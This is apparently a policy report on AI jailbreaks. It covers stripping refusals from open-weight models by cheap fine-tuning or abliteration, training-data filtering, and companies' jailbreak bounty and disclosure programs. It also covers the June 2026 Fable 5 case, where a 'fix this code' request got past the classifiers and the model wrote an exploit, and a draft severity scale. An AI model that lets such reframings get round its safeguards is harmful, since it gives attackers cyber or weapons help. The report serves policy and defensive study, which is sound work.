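Removing the safeguards from an open model is cheap. *Guardrails Under Test* cites research in which fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for less than $200, reduced the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. Another method, abliteration, suppresses refusals by editing the weights directly and needs no training data. People have removed the safeguards from large models within days of release, which is consistent with FAR.AI's experience of breaking each new one in hours. In the pilot, two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Removing safeguards can make a model somewhat less capable, but the loss is uncertain and hard to rely on.

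Size is more of an obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download on July 27, 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal group could rent the hardware, or someone in a permissive country could run a copy with the safeguards removed and sell access to customers, who would need only an account.

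The British and American government testing institutes jointly evaluated the version of K3 that Moonshot hosts. On a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from trying to develop exploits, so an attacker might not need to remove them for this kind of misuse.

K3 was well behind in July, and open-weight and closed developers have both released stronger models since. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months on average, but the gap can be much smaller on some tasks. For example, weaker models matched the findings that Claude Fable 5 produced when jailbroken in June 2026.

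### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could limit the harm even after someone strips out a model's refusals, because the model never learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The models were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the knowledge during as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, whereas a few dozen examples can undo refusal training.

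The same work confirmed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents gets help understanding them. A novice who doesn't know which documents to look for gets much less help, and safeguards against biological weapons are mainly meant to stop novices.

Filtering training data is less promising against cyberattacks. Gleave notes that writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, is not very different from writing an ordinary operating-system driver. A developer can leave out many papers on dangerous biological viruses and still sell a useful model, but it can't do the same with programming.

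OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, but the practice has not become standard. According to Gleave, developers are reluctant to change the most expensive stage of training. Testing data filtering costs much less than training a flagship model. FAR.AI can train a near-replica of a small NVIDIA model for about $100,000, and estimates that one with 120 billion parameters would cost about $2 million.

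Other remedies are at an earlier stage. Gradient routing trains a model to store certain knowledge in one part of the network, which the developer can delete before release. Some researchers are trying to make refusal training harder to undo. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that no open-weight developer has publicly demonstrated a convincing solution, and that hardly anyone funds the work on a large scale.

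### How much time a floor buys

The minimum-cost formula implies that a floor for hosted models helps against an attack only until an open-weight model is capable enough for it. If a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in September, a good floor keeps that ability away from most attackers for eight months. If hosted models gain another dangerous ability in March, the floor helps until open-weight models match that one too, so it stays useful as long as open-weight models are behind.

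Those months are useful if defenders use them. A software company can find and fix flaws with the strongest models before attackers have comparable ones. But Gleave says that some hospitals take more than a year to install security updates, so an eight-month delay would end before they were protected. In biology, a delay gives governments time to stockpile treatments and improve detection. The delay could also be longer in biology, because data filtering can slow open models' progress in that field.

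Where open models can already do what attackers want, a shared minimum standard achieves little against anyone able to use those models. This probably applies to much of what Boko Haram's units asked for, because they used chatbots from 2024 and early 2025, which were less capable than today's best open-weight models. A minimum standard might still stop unskilled people who only know the famous chatbots, which matters for attackers who act alone and on impulse.

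Shared minimum safeguards could cover somewhat more models if companies that host open-weight models for paying customers applied them too. Few people can run a model of K3's size themselves, so most users depend on a host, which could filter requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends placing obligations on these hosts. Attackers with their own hardware or a host in a country without such rules could still use the largest open models, but other attackers would lose access to them.

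## Who can report a jailbreak, and what happens to the report

Red teams such as FAR.AI can report a jailbreak to people they know inside the companies. Others have to use whatever public channel a company offers. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that most developers have no proper channel, that the paid programs impose indefinite secrecy, and that companies grade reports by unpublished criteria. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they know the system well, but only from the reporter's side. The companies' terms support much but not all of their argument.

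### What each company accepts

These are the channels for jailbreaks, as the companies or Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in 2026:

| Company | Channel | Open to | Top reward | Rules on telling others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Only with consent |
| Anthropic | Biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with consent |
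| Anthropic | Biology form | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Anthropic | Cyber program for Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Free to tell other companies; must agree on timing before publishing |
| Google | Feedback tools in the product | Any user | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | | | |

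In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for universal jailbreaks in biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its temporary program ongoing and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants describe their affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses whom to admit. In the earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised the full reward only to the first person whose jailbreak got answers to all five test questions without triggering moderation.

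Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It gives accepted participants the test questions and free access to its latest model with the current filters. Anthropic bases the reward on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which it judges with an internal rubric.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programs as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but on their own pages the companies advertise rewards only for biology. Neither company therefore promises a reward to someone who finds a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons. Starting with biology is defensible, since a failure there could do the most harm. But it also sends paid outsiders to the domain where FAR.AI's tests suggest developers had already done the most work.

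Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that researchers outside these programs have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. This seems too strong for Anthropic. In early 2026, a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* let anyone report a universal jailbreak for biological threats, with no mention of an application or a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). The May 2026 rules for Anthropic's software bug bounty also give an email address for jailbreaks, which differs from the one in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in 2025. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, but makes no such promise for jailbreaks.

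Anthropic is much more open about cyber jailbreaks. It launched a separate program for Claude Fable 5 after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like Anthropic to be equally open about jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons, and other developers to follow.

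OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, is no substitute. It invites reports of problems such as hijacked AI agents but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take a specific step to fix them, so a serious cyber jailbreak might qualify, but a researcher couldn't count on it.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for security flaws, though the distinction is not always clear. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them, while sending reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the feedback tools in Google's product let them mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but not describe the method that had produced it. A company that receives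 only the answer has to work out how the user got it, and may not learn that the same method works on hundreds of other questions.

Chinese developers appear to offer even less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call OpenAI and Anthropic the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, which would exclude companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Longpre and colleagues consulted staff from seven AI developers, none of them Chinese. A report to DeepSeek would also do less good than one to OpenAI, because DeepSeek can't fix downloaded copies of its models. The companies hosting those copies would need a report too.

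OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for a software flaw (Pogorelec, November 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the top reward for a biological jailbreak, but it applies only to exceptional findings. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT has a base reward of up to $30,000, less than the reward for a universal jailbreak. The programs also differ in secrecy, which may matter more than the difference in pay. Longpre and colleagues list OpenAI's program for software flaws among those that allow public disclosure.

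### Reports that nobody answers

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. The report contained screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a highly destructive chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automatic reply. In FAR.AI's test nine months later, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak for chemical weapons. SpaceXAI may have blocked Barton-Cooper's method without saying so, but it had evidently not fixed the wider weakness.

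Michael Fire and Lior Rokach had a similar experience when they told several leading developers about a universal jailbreak. Futurism reported that some didn't respond and others said the jailbreak was outside the scope of their bounty programs. A company may ignore a report because its safety team is overworked or, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, because victims could later use a record of known flaws against it in court.

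Google has given a different reason for not running a disclosure program for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right, because a quick fix can leave a lasting weakness, as UK AISI expected with GPT-5.6. But a company that needs years to repair the weakness also needs examples of it, which it can get cheaply from outside reports. Google's point is a better objection to fixed publication deadlines, which might pass before the company has repaired the weakness.

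The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared how they handle disclosure and bug bounties in its Summer 2026 Safety Index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. That grade covers more than reporting channels, which may explain why Google DeepMind received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for jailbreaks.

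Researchers who do get an answer still depend on the company's judgment. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert to predict the grade. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed could appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders could overrule the expert, but the company would have to publish how often they did.

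### What the secrecy protects

The NDAs cover much more than unfixed jailbreaks and sensitive biology test questions, which companies have good reason to keep quiet. Participants in Anthropic's biology program may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak they found, "even resolved ones", or details of the filters. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

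Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept some of this secrecy. They would still let companies forbid researchers from publishing full prompts and harmful answers. But researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed, and before then they could tell governments and other affected developers about it.

A company could reply that a jailbreak can still be harmful after it is fixed. The fix may stop only one version, and even a general description might help someone find another. The original may also still work on competitors' models. These are fair reasons not to publish a jailbreak soon after one company has fixed it, but the risk to competitors' models is also a strong reason to tell those competitors, which the NDAs don't clearly allow.

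Anthropic treats ordinary software flaws in nearly the opposite way. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports. Anthropic seems to understand that each affected company has to fix a shared flaw. Its cyber program for Claude Fable 5 shows that it can choose to apply the same rule to jailbreaks.

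The secrecy is also one-sided. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, for safety research and related purposes. It could give a jailbreak to OpenAI or add it to a common test, while the person who found it would need permission to do either. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement for sharing such information, but outsiders can't see how much they share. If Anthropic doesn't share a jailbreak and the finder can't, the jailbreak can improve Anthropic's own tests but not a common standard.

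Strict terms may also deter some people from reporting. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of the technology forum Hacker News mostly criticized the GPT-5.5 program, and one wrote that the subject interested them but that an NDA was a lot to ask. These comments are too few to show how many skilled people stay away. But many jailbreakers already post their methods on social media, where the companies see them no sooner than the public does. An NDA meant to prevent publication could lead to more of it if people who refuse to sign post their methods instead.

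### One jailbreak and four companies

Suppose a researcher finds a biological jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. If the researcher joins OpenAI's program, OpenAI can confirm the jailbreak, pay up to $50,000 and block it. The program's NDA covers the finding, so the researcher may not be free to warn the other three companies or to claim Anthropic's reward of up to $35,000. Unless OpenAI tells those companies about the jailbreak, their models may stay vulnerable and the public may be hardly any safer.

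If the researcher signs nothing, they can contact all four companies by filling in Anthropic's form, emailing SpaceXAI and using the feedback tools at Google and OpenAI. They will get no money and possibly no answer, and the companies may close their accounts for asking about weapons. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has 53.

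The forms also miss details that developers need. Staff at AI companies told Longpre and colleagues that they can't fix a flaw without knowing the model's exact version and whether the reporter used a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A researcher could therefore complete four companies' forms without giving any of them enough information to reproduce the jailbreak.

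### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would handle most of these steps. The researcher would pass an identity check and submit the jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it on a common rubric, with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would then have a limited embargo in which to fix it. After that, the researcher could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the participating companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

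Such a body would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so a thief could steal them all in a single break-in. Identity checks would keep out some people with bad intentions but could also discourage researchers who want to stay anonymous. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports, so requiring reporters to identify themselves would not be unusual.

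Grading jailbreaks would be difficult. The clearinghouse would have to try each jailbreak on every company's models to find out which companies to notify, and this would break the companies' usage policies unless they gave permission. It would also need experts who could tell whether an answer about a pathogen was correct and dangerous. The developers would help write the rubric, so those that least want to act on jailbreaks could push to make it lenient.

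If every company were notified at once and acted on the notice, an attacker couldn't keep using a jailbreak on one company's model after another company had fixed it. SpaceXAI could ignore a clearinghouse as easily as it ignored Barton-Cooper, although the published statistics would show its delay. Notifying more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had, say, an independent 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8% with four recipients and 22% with twelve.

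The embargo has to suit companies that work at different speeds. Suppose three developers can fix the jailbreak in two weeks and the fourth needs six months. If the embargo ends after three months, attackers may learn of a method that still works on the fourth model, but waiting for the fourth developer lets the slowest company decide when the public finds out. Publishing only a general description, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to allow, would reduce the risk. But readers would have to trust the clearinghouse's claim that the flaw was serious.

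Funding could also cause two problems. If participating companies pay for the bounties, a company that stays out pays nothing, but the clearinghouse should still warn it about jailbreaks to protect the public. The clearinghouse would also depend on money from the companies it grades. A levy on all developers would solve the first problem, but only a government could impose one.

The published statistics would be the most direct contribution to a common standard, but readers could easily misinterpret them. A model tested by a thousand researchers will probably receive more reports than one tested by ten people, even if the first model is harder to jailbreak. The time each company takes to fix a flaw is easier to compare, as long as someone checks that the fix also stops close variations of the reported prompt. Without that check, a company could improve its figures by blocking only the exact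 prompt in the report.

### From safe harbor to FLARE-AI

Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked with others on parts of this system since 2024. They first argued for a safe harbor, a promise by companies not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. Companies had often made such promises to people who look for software flaws, and the group wanted them extended to safety research on AI models.

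In its current *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy in good faith, but it excludes red-teaming of its models from the policy. It also reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith, and the promise does not rule out closing researchers' accounts. People in a bounty program have permission to test, but anyone else who tries to get weapon instructions out of Claude is violating the usage policy and can't be sure that the promise covers them.

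The group then tested its ideas on flaw reporting with hundreds of red teamers at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a paper by 34 authors that called for better protection of researchers and a shared system for reporting and coordination. Myers, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported that the team would build a prototype website for standardized reports and was discussing a trial of a "Disclosure Coordination Center".

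The team released the website as FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026. A reporter first answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the site shows only the fields that apply. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30. The site produces a file in a standard format that other organizations' computers can read, and suggests which developers, databases and security bodies should get it. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves.

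The team designed the form after consulting 49 people from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It also compared the 12 existing systems in its survey. Nine of them allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organizations. These figures aren't directly comparable with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's much less favorable account of jailbreak reporting, because only four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers, and some of those exclude jailbreaks. The rest include incident databases and government security agencies, which can record a jailbreak but can't fix the model.

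One of FLARE-AI's connections is to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at the center and the university's AI security team review the report and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice about it. This would cover two parts of the proposed clearinghouse, receiving reports and notifying several companies. The researcher would still get no bounty, and the developers would not have agreed on how to grade the jailbreak.

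FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues wrote that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly, and that they were still building the other connections. They gave no usage figures, and they invited visitors to file a "first test report". Before the launch, Longpre told Myers that the framework "has to become common and accepted practice" and that companies would need to change their policies.

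The US government has also ordered a clearinghouse, but its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and their repair. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) of June 5 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with voluntary help from the AI industry. Carnegie Mellon University expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to be well placed to pass reports to the clearinghouse. However, the order describes flaws in software, and it is unclear whether a prompt that gets a model to help with a weapon would count as one.

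FLARE-AI also can't release anyone from an NDA. A participant in OpenAI's or Anthropic's biology program who wanted to send a jailbreak to CERT/CC would first have to ask the company for permission.

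## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to joint work on a standard, but only after the US government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

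| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about the jailbreak |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

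The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

### A request to repair code

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer whom Anthropic asked for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

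Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Anthropic also acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch works, but attackers can use them as a starting point.

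### How serious it was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws when tested on the same material. It said every model it tested could also write the one exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing that wasn't already available.

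Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would slip through. It calls these extra blocks a "safety margin" and says Amazon's technique got past only them. That explanation fits the repaired code better than the exploit. Anthropic's list of what the classifiers should stop, published in July, puts exploit development in the "high-risk" category, so by the company's own rules the exploit was a real failure, though apparently a harmless one.

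According to CNAS, the administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026, Politico) reports that a White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had been consulted on Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence.

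Officials and Anthropic may have been judging different things. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that one official told Axios other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, what Amazon extracted matters less than what the safeguards still blocked. If a simple rewording could get past them two days after launch, a more determined attacker might reach the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's own jailbreak of Fable 5 supports this worry better than Amazon's report does. Anthropic replies that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak.

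Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. He organized an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. But Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, so the signatures are weak evidence about this jailbreak, though they are good evidence about what defenders ordinarily do with AI models.

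According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic's account is fair, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly failed. The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor, but most of it comes from Anthropic or someone Anthropic chose, and the government has not published a technical case to the contrary.

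### How the report reached the government

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and that officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was instead answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios, which did not name them.

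Both sides agree that they talked at length on June 12 before the order arrived. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without providing details of the threat. The accounts differ more in tone than in substance. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and wouldn't withdraw a product over it, and officials took this as a lack of seriousness.

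The jailbreak may also have been an opportunity to impose controls that some officials already wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic added about 50 organizations to an approved list for access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak. The company was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time, though Sacks denied any connection.

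### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and that the remaining answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks other ways of rewording a request.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit. For the code in Amazon's report, the fix may therefore have moved the work to another Anthropic model instead of preventing it. The fix would help more where Fable 5 can find flaws that Opus 4.8 can't.

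The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but has not said how many more, which makes the trade-off hard to judge. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without weakening the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the fix had weakened it in this way, and that most of the affected organizations would never qualify for Mythos.

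Anthropic's other changes address more than one technique. It opened the unpaid reporting program for cyber jailbreaks and said it was forming a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also began drafting the shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the partners also hope to agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak. A shared definition would remove one of the differences that make companies' test results hard to compare.

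Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

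### Disclosure or government force

Private disclosure had not changed Fable 5 by the afternoon of June 12. Anthropic had known of the finding for a few days at most, so this was hardly a fair test of disclosure. But within 18 days of the order, the company had trained a classifier, recruited some of its largest competitors to work on a common scale, and made several promises to the government. Herrera and Nolan cite a June 18 Politico report that a framework for judging future jailbreaks was part of the deal under negotiation. The scale therefore seems to be at least partly a term of that deal.

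Amazon's report still mattered because it determined what the settlement was about, although the urgency came from the government. If the government had acted only over Chinese access to Mythos, the two sides would more likely have negotiated over how Anthropic vets its customers.

Reports that came without an order had narrower effects. The UK AI Security Institute's findings led OpenAI to repair its safeguards, but no shared standard is known to have resulted. When the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic disputed that the posted examples showed a real jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The comparison is imperfect because CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a claim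 by an unnamed second researcher among the reports that alarmed the administration.

A comparison with Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI is more troubling. That report contained evidence of AI help with a chemical weapon and received an automatic reply, while a report mostly about repairing flawed code led to a major product being taken off the market. The chemical weapon finding was surely more dangerous, but Barton-Cooper didn't have access to the Treasury secretary.

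This one case shows that competitors can start drafting a common scale within three weeks when a government wants one. It doesn't show that they will finish or follow it, or that pressure would work the same way on a company with better relations with the White House. The government may also be unable to use the same method again. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the underlying powers were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

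There is little sign that companies outside the dispute changed their models because of it. Jassy had told Bessent that all the leading models' cyber abilities were a concern, yet the order covered only Anthropic's. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and patches software flaws, was not restricted. Google was helping to draft the severity scale, but its filter still blocked none of the plain cyber requests in tests FAR.AI published in July.

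Moussouris says that every US developer is now under pressure to make its models block too much, to avoid being singled out next. She doesn't name any company that has done so. In September, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate security work. That fits her claim, but Astra's abilities alone gave OpenAI enough reason to be strict.

### If Amazon had set a deadline

Telling Anthropic privately was the first step of coordinated disclosure, but the companies seem to have lacked an agreed timetable and a neutral party to consult when they disagreed. Anthropic announced its fix 18 days after the order. If Amazon had allowed a period typical in software security, such as 90 days, Anthropic would have had ample time, and its customers could have kept using the model.

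A neutral coordinator could also have tried the technique on other companies' models at the start. CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA do this for every newly reported jailbreak, then assess its severity and manage its publication. Officials would then have had an independent check on Anthropic's main argument before deciding whether to restrict Fable 5. Instead, Anthropic made the argument under a deadline, to people who had already stopped trusting its assurances.

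An embargo would not have prevented the order, however. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers tell governments during an embargo, so Jassy could have made the same call and Commerce could have sent the same letter. A deadline also does not resolve a disagreement about how severe a jailbreak is.

A calmer process might also have produced less. Given 90 days to respond to a finding it considered minor, Anthropic could have adjusted a filter or done nothing, and would have had no pressing reason to call Microsoft and Google. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, 90 days would have been far too long to leave it working. The right length for an embargo depends on how severe the flaw is, which the two sides had no agreed way to measure.

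The new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities may not sort reports of jailbreaks, although Axios expected it to. When the White House launched it in July, Moussouris described its work as coordinating scans, validating findings and prioritizing repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic has promised to take part.

### Who will report the next one

An engineer at Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched", and that others were sorry they never got to use Fable 5. Security researchers rely on these models in their work. Some may keep quiet about a minor jailbreak if they think reporting it could make everyone lose access to the model or lead to a stricter filter.

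Developers also have a new reason for caution. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by choosing Moussouris as a reviewer, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". A company that expects its outside experts to be drawn into the dispute may show the next report to fewer of them, even though independent review was one of the few things that helped the public understand this one.

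A call to officials in Washington took a leading product off sale for more than two weeks, so a competitor with a jailbreak could now see more advantage in calling officials than in telling the developer. No public evidence shows that the five unnamed companies had this motive. Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks encourages people to report to the company instead, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, so it is unclear whether the episode has discouraged reporting.

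## Shared scales for rating jailbreaks and judging safeguards

In July 2026, soon after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It borrowed the idea from CVSS, the score that security teams use for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published in June by a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Developers will therefore keep facing jailbreaks, and will probably still need such a scale to decide which ones to fix first.

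### Four scores and a total

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only cyberattacks. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first is *capability gain*, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and whose misuse would have severe consequences. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.

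*Breadth* is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets 0.

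The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if each axis is roughly logarithmic too, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that works on ten times as many tasks and reaches ten times as many attackers could do about a hundred times the damage.

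Two rules modify the total. If capability gain is zero, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader may raise the level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

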